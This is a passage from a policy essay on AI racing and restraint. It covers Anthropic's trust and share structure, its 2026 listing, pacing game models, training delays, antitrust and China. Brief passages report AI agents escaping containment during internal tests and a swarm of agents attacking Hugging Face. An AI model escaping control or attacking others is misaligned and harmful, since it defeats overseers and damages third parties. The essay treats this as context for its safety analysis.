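Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start and later added a Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body of five people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees have no financial interest in the company's success, and they choose their own successors. Their power comes from a special class of share, one of five that Anthropic described to investors:

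| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes Class T directors | No |
| F | Company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

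Press reports often simplify this structure. The founders' 50.1% of the vote applies to general shareholder matters, including the election of some directors, but not to the election of the Class T directors. Each founder still active at the company has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can decide while all seven remain, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. According to Financial Express, their Class A shares give each of them another 1.6% of the total vote, which brings the seven to about 61%.

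The trust's majority on the board is less secure than it looks. Boston 25 News explains that the trust directly elects only three of the seven directors, and that other shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect three more. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) states that the trust elects four, but the trust only nominates the fourth, and nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are likely to control that committee. Its members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of the founders, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

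Suppose the trustees wanted the board to replace Dario Amodei because he planned to release a dangerous model. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust has no direct power to dismiss him, so four directors would have to agree. The trust could replace the three directors it elects until all of them supported the change. It would need the founders' committee's consent to install a seventh director who agreed with them, or to remove one who did not. The founders couldn't choose the seventh director alone either, because the trust nominates the candidate.

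If the two sides never agreed on a nominee, the seat would be empty and the board could split three against three. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), reports that under the rules before the listing, the chief executive broke such ties. If that rule still applies, Amodei could cast the deciding vote in a dispute over his own plans.

Shareholders can also overrule the trust itself. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the lawyers who designed the trust explained that a large enough majority of shareholders could override it, and that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. They defended the override as a safeguard for shareholders if the arrangement went wrong, and called the trust a modest experiment. But the public cannot check the exact terms. Shortly before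 the listing, loops found no override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, reads the 2026 prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees' voting power here depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, which should favour people who care about more than their own wealth. But these employees also work for the company whose plans the trust might want to stop, and OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023.

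According to the Los Angeles Times, the founders keep control until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. He thinks the trust is a sensible governing body but does not look like one built mainly for AI safety. He also thinks it would gain full power only after AGI had probably arrived.

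For now, Anthropic's structure protects the company well against outside investors but poorly against its founders. Its defenders can reply that this is deliberate. The founders know the technology and have the employees' confidence, while a board that the trust fully controlled might make a bad decision and lose the staff, as OpenAI's did. That is a good argument if the founders stay careful, but the structure doesn't protect the public if they change their minds or are sincerely convinced that humanity is safer when Anthropic stays ahead.

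### What the stock market can still do

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion, a small part of which went to existing shareholders. The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at around $2 trillion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei promised that day to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure".

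Anthropic is more cautious in its prospectus, where it writes that it "cannot assure" investors that it will achieve its purpose or that the expected benefits will follow. The purpose is therefore no guarantee, though such legal caution does not suggest that Anthropic is insincere. Anthropic also warns that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the public benefit, even when this hurts shareholders in the near term. An investor who bought shares after that warning would find it harder to complain about a delay.

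Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but they can push down the share price by selling. A lower price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of employees' pay. Most existing holders have agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to 180 days, a period that ends in May 2027. An engineer who planned to sell shares that month to buy a house would have a personal reason to oppose a costly delay in April.

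Suppliers may constrain Anthropic more than shareholders do. The Tech Portal reports that $69.8 billion of the company's spending commitments fall due within 12 months, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter pace, and no trust can postpone those payments. But the listing also made Anthropic better able to wait. Its cash at the end of September, the proceeds from the listing and another $26 billion from a private share sale came to about $237 billion. That would cover more than three years of payments at this rate without any revenue, though salaries and rising commitments would shorten the period.

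Going public also forces a company to disclose more. Gadinis thinks this could restrain Anthropic as much as its formal structure does, because investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust. He is probably right about finances and visible accidents, which affect the share price, but investors have less reason to ask about a danger that would fall mostly on people who own no shares.

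### Pledges of stock and personal wealth

Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a fund for the public benefit, and its founders have committed to give away 80% of their wealth. At the offering price, the company's issued shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so 5% would be about $55 billion. Each founder's holding, including options, was worth about $20 billion.

These large sums address the benefit side of the claim, because people who never buy anything from Anthropic could gain from its success. Their effect on how carefully the company develops AI is less clear. If a safety delay lowered the share price by 10%, a founder would lose $400 million he meant to keep, and the causes he supports would lose $1.6 billion. A founder who doesn't care about luxury might still hurry so that he could pay for more vaccines.

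### Promising to share a windfall

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a more general promise in 2020, the windfall clause. A company that signed one would commit to giving away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large compared with the world economy. The share owed would rise in bands, like an income tax, and a company with ordinary profits would owe nothing.

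Suppose the world produces $120 trillion a year and a company signs a clause with these bands:

| Annual profit | Share given away |
|---|---|
| Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| From $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| Above $1.2 trillion | 20% |

If the company made $3 trillion in profit from AGI in one year, it would give away $10.8 billion from the middle band and $360 billion from the top one. The total of about $371 billion is 12% of that profit, or about $45 for every person on Earth. If the company thought it had a 1% chance of such a year when it signed, the promise would cost it only $3.7 billion on average.

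A company should therefore find the promise much easier to make before anyone knows who will win. A company that later owed $371 billion could try to avoid paying by spending revenue on data centres before it counted as profit, moving profits to a subsidiary or lobbying for permission to change the terms. By then it might be more powerful than the governments trying to collect. The clause would also do little to slow a race, because the winner would still keep 88% of the prize.

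No frontier company is known to have adopted a windfall clause in this form. OpenAI's profit cap had a similar aim and would have required the company to give away far more after an extreme success, but it lasted only six years. Anthropic's 5% pledge is easier to carry out, because the fund can receive shares now and nobody needs to define an extraordinary profit. But the percentage doesn't rise if Anthropic becomes one of the richest organisations in history.

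### What a real test would look like

Kreps expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. A costly decision about whether to delay a dangerous product would be such a test only if the danger fell mainly on outsiders and no law required the delay. Otherwise the company might delay just to protect its reputation or obey the law. The decision would test the structure as well as the leaders' consciences only if the leaders also wanted to release the product.

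Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that banks are eager to buy, and a rival plans to launch a similar one in three weeks. The trust's directors want three more months of tests because they fear the model could help someone start an epidemic. By section 3's figures, the delay would cost about $3.4 billion in sales. If the founders agreed to it, the public would learn that they were sincere. The structure would have held if the founders objected but the trust's directors found a fourth vote, stopped the release and were still in office a year later.

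The equivalent at OpenAI would be for the foundation's safety committee to halt a release that Altman wanted, and for that decision to survive the reaction of staff and investors. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was costly for OpenAI, but it is little evidence of the committee's power if managers made the decision themselves. It also matters who made Anthropic's decision to delay training after its listing (section 8).

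Even a trust that passed this test could stop only its own company. If the rival launched with the same dangerous ability after three weeks, the delay would have postponed the public's exposure to it by only those three weeks, while Anthropic lost three months of sales. The trust's directors might therefore vote against the delay, for the same reason Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

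## Whether competing companies can slow down together

Anthropic's trustees would have a better reason to delay a dangerous model if they expected rivals to do the same. Premise 4 therefore also depends on whether companies can restrain one another by pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

The first game in section 4 suggests that competing companies can't slow down together, because each gains by going fast whatever its rival does. But the companies in that game choose only once. Real companies watch each other for years, and one that slows down can speed up again if its rival doesn't slow down too.

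### When pacing can last

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that develop AI and can change their speed at any time, from zero to a fixed maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed below that maximum and determines the level of capability up to which AI is harmless. When the more advanced firm passes that level, both firms face a risk of disaster, which may grow as that firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

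Suppose the two firms are level and exactly at the threshold. They can pace, advancing only as fast as safety does and running no risk, or they can race at full speed. Pacing together is worth at least as much to them as racing together if

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(a − b)

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, a is how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit, and b is how strongly its rival's capability lowers that profit. The effective hazard is the constant annual risk of disaster that would give racing the same value as the actual, changing risk does.

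For example, suppose g is 0.5, a is 0.5 and b is 0.3, and one unit of capability is a year of full-speed progress. If both firms race, their profits grow by 0.5 − 0.3 = 20% a year. If both pace, they advance half as fast, so their profits grow by 10% a year. Racing therefore adds (1 − 0.5) × (0.5 − 0.3) = 10 percentage points of growth, and is worth the risk only if the hazard is below 10% a year. At a discount rate of 30% a year, permanent pacing is worth 5 times a firm's current annual profit. Permanent racing is worth 6.7 times that profit if the hazard is 5% a year, but only 4 times if it is 15%.

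Even when pacing together is better for both firms, they may still race. A firm that is ahead has to decide whether to hold back at the threshold while its rival keeps racing. Holding back costs it (1 − g)a, or 25% a year in this example, because its own progress slows and its rival's doesn't. This gives three ranges:

| Effective hazard | Stable behaviour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Racing | Each firm can earn more by racing than it would from pacing together |
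| 10% to 25% a year | Racing or pacing | Pacing pays if the rival paces too, and racing pays if the rival always races |
| Above 25% a year | Pacing | A leader prefers to hold back even if its rival always races |

In the middle range, the firms' behaviour depends on what they expect of each other. Two pacing firms keep pacing if each knows that cheating would make the other race. Two racing firms keep racing because one that slowed down alone would lose its lead and gain only a short period of safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down alone earns about 1.5% less than one that races throughout. A visible delay or a public promise, even one that no court would enforce, could therefore change the outcome by changing those expectations. Below the middle range, a firm would break its promise even if it trusted its rival.

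Nobody knows the real values. If the example's values were right, a 10% chance of catastrophe spread over ten years, or about 1% a year, would be far too small to sustain pacing. Gan's lower scenario, a 25% chance within 18 months, or about 19% a year, would fall in the middle range. A company that believes the hazard is 5% will race even if its rival believes it is 15%.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, firms would give up less growth by pacing, and the cutoffs would fall from 10% and 25% to 4% and 10%. Pacing is harder when firms start late. Two evenly matched firms that are already far past the threshold keep racing, because they would have to give up too much growth while waiting for safety to catch up, and their existing models would stay dangerous in the meantime.

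The firms ignore everyone else's losses, as in the first game in section 4, so they may start slowing down at a time that suits them but is much too late for the public.

### Models that rivals cannot see

The model so far assumes that each firm can see the other's progress. Frontier companies often can't see this, because they use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay before a firm's progress becomes public. During the delay, a firm can secretly race while its rival paces. If the delay is a year and g is 0.5, the cheating firm is half a year of full-speed progress ahead when its rival finds out, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races.

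With the figures from the example, their formula implies that pacing can survive a delay of up to 22 months if the hazard is a constant 15% a year. At 11%, the limit is only about four months, because pacing is then barely better than racing and even a small gain from cheating is enough to end it. Above 25%, pacing can survive any delay.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could report its progress before release, so that rivals learn of it sooner. These reports matter as much as the evaluators' access, because rivals remain as uncertain as before if an evaluator confirms that the company follows its safety rules but keeps its newest model's abilities confidential.

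Secrecy is probably more dangerous than Fudenberg and Koh's model implies. They assume that an unreleased AI system brings neither profit nor risk, but the agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 did so during internal tests.

### What one company can achieve alone

In Gan's main scenario from section 4, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan calculated how it would change if one of the three companies cut its research share from 50% and the others chose their best response:

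| Research share of the company that slows down | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if a rule held all three to the first share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One company's restraint achieves only 27–30% of the reduction that a common rule would, and most of that comes from the company's own slower development. In the first row, the probability would be about 61% even if its rivals did not react. When one company holds back slightly, its rivals speed up rather than slow down if the prize is small enough compared with their existing businesses.

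Gan concludes that companies would not keep a voluntary promise to move at a common pace, because each would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies can keep such a promise if the danger is great enough. The results differ mainly because companies in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot respond to cheating. A voluntary slowdown therefore depends on rivals noticing a breach and responding before the cheater gains too much.

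Gan also describes a way to slow the race without limiting anyone's speed. If every company published its discoveries about capabilities immediately, no company could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. The companies would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. But late or incomplete publication would restart the race, and foreign rivals could use the published findings.

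### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter. According to Fudenberg and Koh, they urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. They asked for a way to slow down, which is a more modest request than an immediate slowdown.

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In 2023, he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believed that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

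Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators employee-like access. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not slow development.

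Amodei's rivals replied quickly. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes Altman as agreeing and saying that pacing had been a primary topic of recent discussions at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote that Amodei was right, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. None of these replies set a date or a limit. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

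On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Gan, they agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the controls work, use an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and includes no penalties and no limits on the speed of development.

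Gan therefore expects the accord will not slow the race. Audits could lower the risk by making companies do more safety work, but each company would still gain as much as before from speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, audits could also help by revealing hidden progress to rivals, but the accord does not require companies to publish the results. Its signatories mention that it might later become law, which would make the audits compulsory but still leave each company free to choose its own speed.

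### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei wanted to improve the model's security and its alignment with human intentions, and he said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

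Gan's figures give a rough idea of the cost of slowing down alone. When three companies are level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize. If only one delayed by six weeks, its chance would fall to about 31%. If the prize were worth $1 trillion, this would cost the company about $23 billion on average. If all three delayed by six weeks, each would still have a one-in-three chance.

The pause probably set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic had also been speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. An improvement that took a year at the old pace would now take six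 months, or about seven and a half with the full delay.

Before its stock market listing, Anthropic had already decided to delay pretraining by more than a month. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that the prospectus of 26 October mentioned this recent decision. Anthropic listed it among the risks to investors. Amodei supported the delay, so it is not evidence that Anthropic's trust could impose one against his wishes.

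The delay went further than some of Anthropic's earlier promises because the company did not wait for its rivals. In June, according to Tech Trenches, it had pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. Amodei still wrote in September that limits on speed would require coordination across the industry. A six-week delay is compatible with that view, since a company may be able to delay briefly on its own but need its rivals to join a longer delay. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic could set a good example from second place. If he is right, Anthropic could slow down much more.

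Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's delay because, as Tech Trenches notes, they never saw the original November date and will not see when training starts. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees from model development to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). These transfers could slow the company for longer than the delay.

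### Proposals for a speed limit

In the same essay, Amodei argued for a law covering all frontier companies. It would require them to assess risks before training a new frontier model, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and officials could block the training or use of a model if its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities.

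Amodei's most specific limit on speed is a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research intended to make later models more capable. He wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than earlier ones, and to let an agency extend it.

A waiting period could also make being first less valuable. In section 3's example of ever-faster development, a company three months behind soon fell several generations behind. If each generation depends on help from the one before, a 90-day wait would make every generation take at least about three months, so a company three months behind would never be more than about one generation behind.

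The weak point of an agreement to slow down is the exemption for safety research. A model that learns to find errors in another model's reasoning may make that other model both safer and more capable, so a company could classify a lot of capability research as safety work. Evaluators with access to the company's projects could challenge these classifications, but only if they were free to report what they found.

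A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal. According to UA.News, they want adjustable limits on how far a superintelligence can surpass humans. A company would have to show it could handle the risks of one level before moving to the next, starting with whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. They also want companies to agree on safety guidelines, because otherwise a careful company would lose out to careless ones.

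This is close to the pacing that Fudenberg and Koh study, in which capability never passes the safety threshold. But the firms in their model know exactly where the threshold is. OpenAI proposes to track capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts the next piece of text. Companies calculate it differently, as OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged, and it does not measure safety. Altman and Brockman also left unclear what governments would do and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's proposal is stronger on enforcement.

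Other companies' releases show no obvious slowdown. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic released two new models on 9 November. Releases are a poor measure of pacing, though, because companies may have trained the models months earlier. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern, a follower keeps racing after the leader slows down, and slows down only once it has caught up. Google's releases could therefore reflect either a continuing race or the beginning of pacing. Better evidence would be whether Google and OpenAI delayed their next training runs after catching up with Anthropic.

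### Antitrust law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing on prices or limiting output together. An agreement not to train stronger models for six months could look like an agreement to limit output. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

The law treats some cooperation more leniently. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that qualifying joint research and standard-setting fall under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Shared testing methods would fit this category more easily than a joint limit on the speed of development. But Gan also notes a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that the regular meetings planned under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

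Companies can also slow down without an agreement. A company that sees a rival delay training may decide on its own to do the same, and such independent decisions do not normally break antitrust law. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model does not require a contract. But exchanging confidential training plans to check on one another might create a legal problem for companies, which is another reason to have independent evaluators do the checking.

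Legislation could remove the antitrust obstacle almost entirely. If Congress limited how fast companies could develop AI, they would only be obeying the law by slowing down. An antitrust exemption that let companies choose their own limit would be riskier, because they could use it to protect their profits.

### The charge of forming a cartel

A joint slowdown could be profitable even if AI were perfectly safe. Suppose three companies each spend $40 billion a year developing new models and agree to halve that spending. If their prices stay the same, each saves $20 billion a year, and customers wait longer for better products. Companies therefore have a reason to exaggerate the danger. Competitors can also use technical cooperation to avoid costly improvements, as the German carmakers in section 5 did.

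Pacing need not reduce competition for customers. Gan notes that a common rule would move computing power from research to serving customers, but the model has no prices, so we cannot conclude from it that customers would gain. A well-designed rule would limit only the development of dangerous capabilities, leave companies free to compete on price and service, and let an independent agency decide when to tighten or lift it. This would answer most of the cartel objection, but customers would still wait longer for new models.

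Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the rules would keep new competitors out because large companies can afford many lawyers and would end up writing the rules. He also complains that Amodei doesn't say how to control the officials who would have the power to stop a model, Freedom Bunker reports.

Anthropic's policy proposal from June partly answers the concern about new competitors. According to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (The Decoder), its rules would apply only to developers who train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would be exempt, but a growing company would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company earning $500 million would spend 10% of its revenue on it,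 while Anthropic would spend less than 0.1%. Charging fees in proportion to revenue, or having the government pay for the tests, would reduce this disadvantage.

The evidence about Anthropic's motives is mixed. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for damage their carelessness causes, even if they follow the rules, and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws. A company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for either. But in October a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress was leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News also cites, doubts the charge of regulatory capture because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate over AI rules is public.

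Le Pogam's concern about officials applies whatever Anthropic's motives are. Amodei's proposal would require officials to follow clear procedures when they block a model, and companies could ask courts to enforce those procedures. Such legal safeguards can limit favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but they cannot ensure that an agency understands the technology well enough to make good decisions.

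### The fear of losing to China

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how much they can slow down without losing their lead. If they were nine months ahead and halved their speed while Chinese companies continued at the Americans' former pace, the Chinese companies would catch up after 18 months. The Americans would have gained nine months for safety work.

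That is less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The calculation may be too pessimistic, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would probably progress more slowly if those models improved more slowly. Even so, an American slowdown of a year or two would probably require a larger lead or Chinese cooperation.

Amodei wants to pursue both. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. But measures to hold China back make it harder to persuade its government to cooperate. Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the September essay an attempt to preserve American dominance and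 exclude China from governing AI. Trump rejected a slowdown for the opposite reason, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

Fudenberg and Koh suggest their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If both governments believed the danger was great enough, each would have a selfish reason to slow down. But secrecy would be a greater problem than it is between American companies. OpenAI can let outside researchers work in its offices, whereas neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors into a military laboratory.

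American law cannot bind Chinese developers, so slowing them down would require an agreement that the American and Chinese governments could each verify. Inspectors might start with large data centres, which are harder to hide than a new training method, but they could not tell from the number of chips how efficiently a developer was using them.

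## Whether slower or less competitive development would serve humanity better

Premise 5 says that a feasible alternative would do better than the race. That alternative can be slower development, less competition or both. Either can happen without the other. Several companies can develop AI slowly under a common rule, and a monopolist may hurry because its government fears China. Slower development delays any benefits of AGI, and less competition can leave everyone dependent on a few people.

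### What a year's delay costs

If AGI would cure disease and end poverty, delaying it would mean more deaths. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, and argues that AI far more capable than people might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

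About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose AGI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, and count only people now alive. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability that AGI kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. Other assumptions change the threshold:

| Assumption | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
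| AGI would prevent all deaths | 0.75 percentage points |
| AGI would prevent half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
| AGI would prevent a tenth of all deaths | 0.08 points |
| AGI would prevent all deaths, but extinction would also cost ten future lives for every person now alive | 0.07 points |

Someone who expects humanity to last for many thousands of years would count far more future people, which would bring the threshold close to zero. But delay could also harm future people by leaving humanity exposed for longer to other dangers that AGI could remove, such as engineered plagues. If these dangers carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, the near-zero threshold would rise to about 0.17 points. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish people who value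 their own survival should accept even greater risks.

If researchers learned nothing about safety during the year, the delay would cause up to 60 million deaths and prevent none. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, a year's work has to remove 7.5% of the risk to reach the 0.75-point threshold. At a 5% risk it has to remove 15%, and at a 1% risk 75%. People who value lives in the same way may therefore disagree about delay only because they differ on the size of the risk or the speed of safety research. In Gan's main scenario, a delay of at most a year cuts the risk by 28 points, far more than the 0.75-point threshold, but that scenario starts from an assumed risk of 75%.

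Delay would also postpone any improvements AGI made to people's quality of life. If AGI made every year of life twice as good without making lives longer, someone with 40 years left would lose one eightieth of the value of her remaining life by waiting a year. The threshold would then be 1.25 percentage points. AGI might double the quality of life of a person in extreme poverty, but only if it reached her. She would lose much less from a year's delay if she would have had to wait ten more years for electricity anyway.

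Delay is easier to justify if it mainly slows economic growth. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. By that standard, a delay that cost each American $5,000 and caused no deaths would need to cut the risk of death by only 0.05 percentage points to be worthwhile. Jones also notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its national income during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

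### How long to wait

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. If success raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, an immediate launch would increase average life expectancy unless the risk of killing everyone exceeded 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The average doesn't reflect how unattractive such a gamble can be, and Bostrom acknowledges that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years.

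He then allows safety research to reduce the risk over time. The best delay, in years, is

(1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If the logarithm is negative, the formula recommends launching immediately. Bostrom uses 2.5% for m₀ and 0.07% for m₁. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months for an initial risk of 20% and nine years for a risk of 50%. For a risk of 5%, he finds no reason to wait.

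These delays are probably too short because Bostrom's simplified model of mortality overstates how many people die each year at present. The average person has about 40 years left, so he gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Only 0.75% of people actually die each year, because most people alive today will die decades from now. With the actual rate, the same formula gives a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months when the initial risk is 20%. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but the correction matters far more than most of the refinements Bostrom adds.

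The best delay also depends on a person's age and health. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1% chance of dying within a year, so a year's delay benefits her even if it makes AGI only slightly safer. A patient with a 50% chance of dying this year benefits from the delay only if immediate AGI would have more than a 50% chance of killing him. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose. But a surgeon asks each patient for consent, whereas an AI company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on the 20-year-old and the dying man together. Not all older people favour an earlier launch, either. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom wrote at the age of 58 that he found the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

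Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves future generations out of its calculation and does not recommend a policy. A critic on the forum LessWrong predicted that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he did not consider the paper's perspective the correct view overall, but that it might be part of a better one.

### Growth and survival

The value of AI also depends on how much extra wealth improves people's lives. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) examines how long a society should use AI that speeds up economic growth but could kill everyone in any year. If AI raises incomes by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, using it for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's income.

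If a year of life is worth six times a year's income today, the society should start using AI. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the society should eventually stop. If every doubling of income improves life by the same amount, it should stop after 40 years, when incomes will have grown about 50-fold, with a one in three risk of extinction along the way. If each doubling improves life only half as much as the one before, it should stop after about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

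Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also lengthens lives, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra money does. An AGI that mainly cured diseases would therefore justify faster development than one that mainly made rich people richer.

In this model, AI is equally dangerous every year, so a pause does not make it safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model so that people could make AI safer during a pause. An error in the code initially hid some of the results, and after a correction in August 2025 the calculations showed that pausing was the better choice in some cases.

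### The pause that a race prevents

Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then study the actual system. He therefore advises reaching AGI quickly and deploying it slowly, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause before wide deployment lasts between a few months and a few years. Gan makes a compatible assumption, that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month race.

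A company in a close race cannot easily pause. The typical leader in recent years stayed ahead for about seven weeks, so it would lose first place long before a one-year pause ended. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its own lead, since this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he recognises that strong competition leaves little time for it. So even someone who accepts his case for reaching AGI quickly has a reason to want less competition near the end of the race.

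His advice assumes that a company can safely keep AGI under control while studying it. That is doubtful, because agents escaped during tests in the summer of 2026. A company that could not contain AGI needs to pause before building it.

Pausing at the wrong time can also backfire. If people stop too early and nothing bad happens, they may refuse to stop later. Research can move to less careful developers, or a temporary ban can become permanent. If chips and methods keep improving during a pause, AI may advance suddenly when the pause ends. Growing computing power can also offset much of the effect of restraint. By Gan's figures, halving the share that every company devotes to making models stronger lengthens the race only from 18 months to 22.

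### Slowing the use of AI

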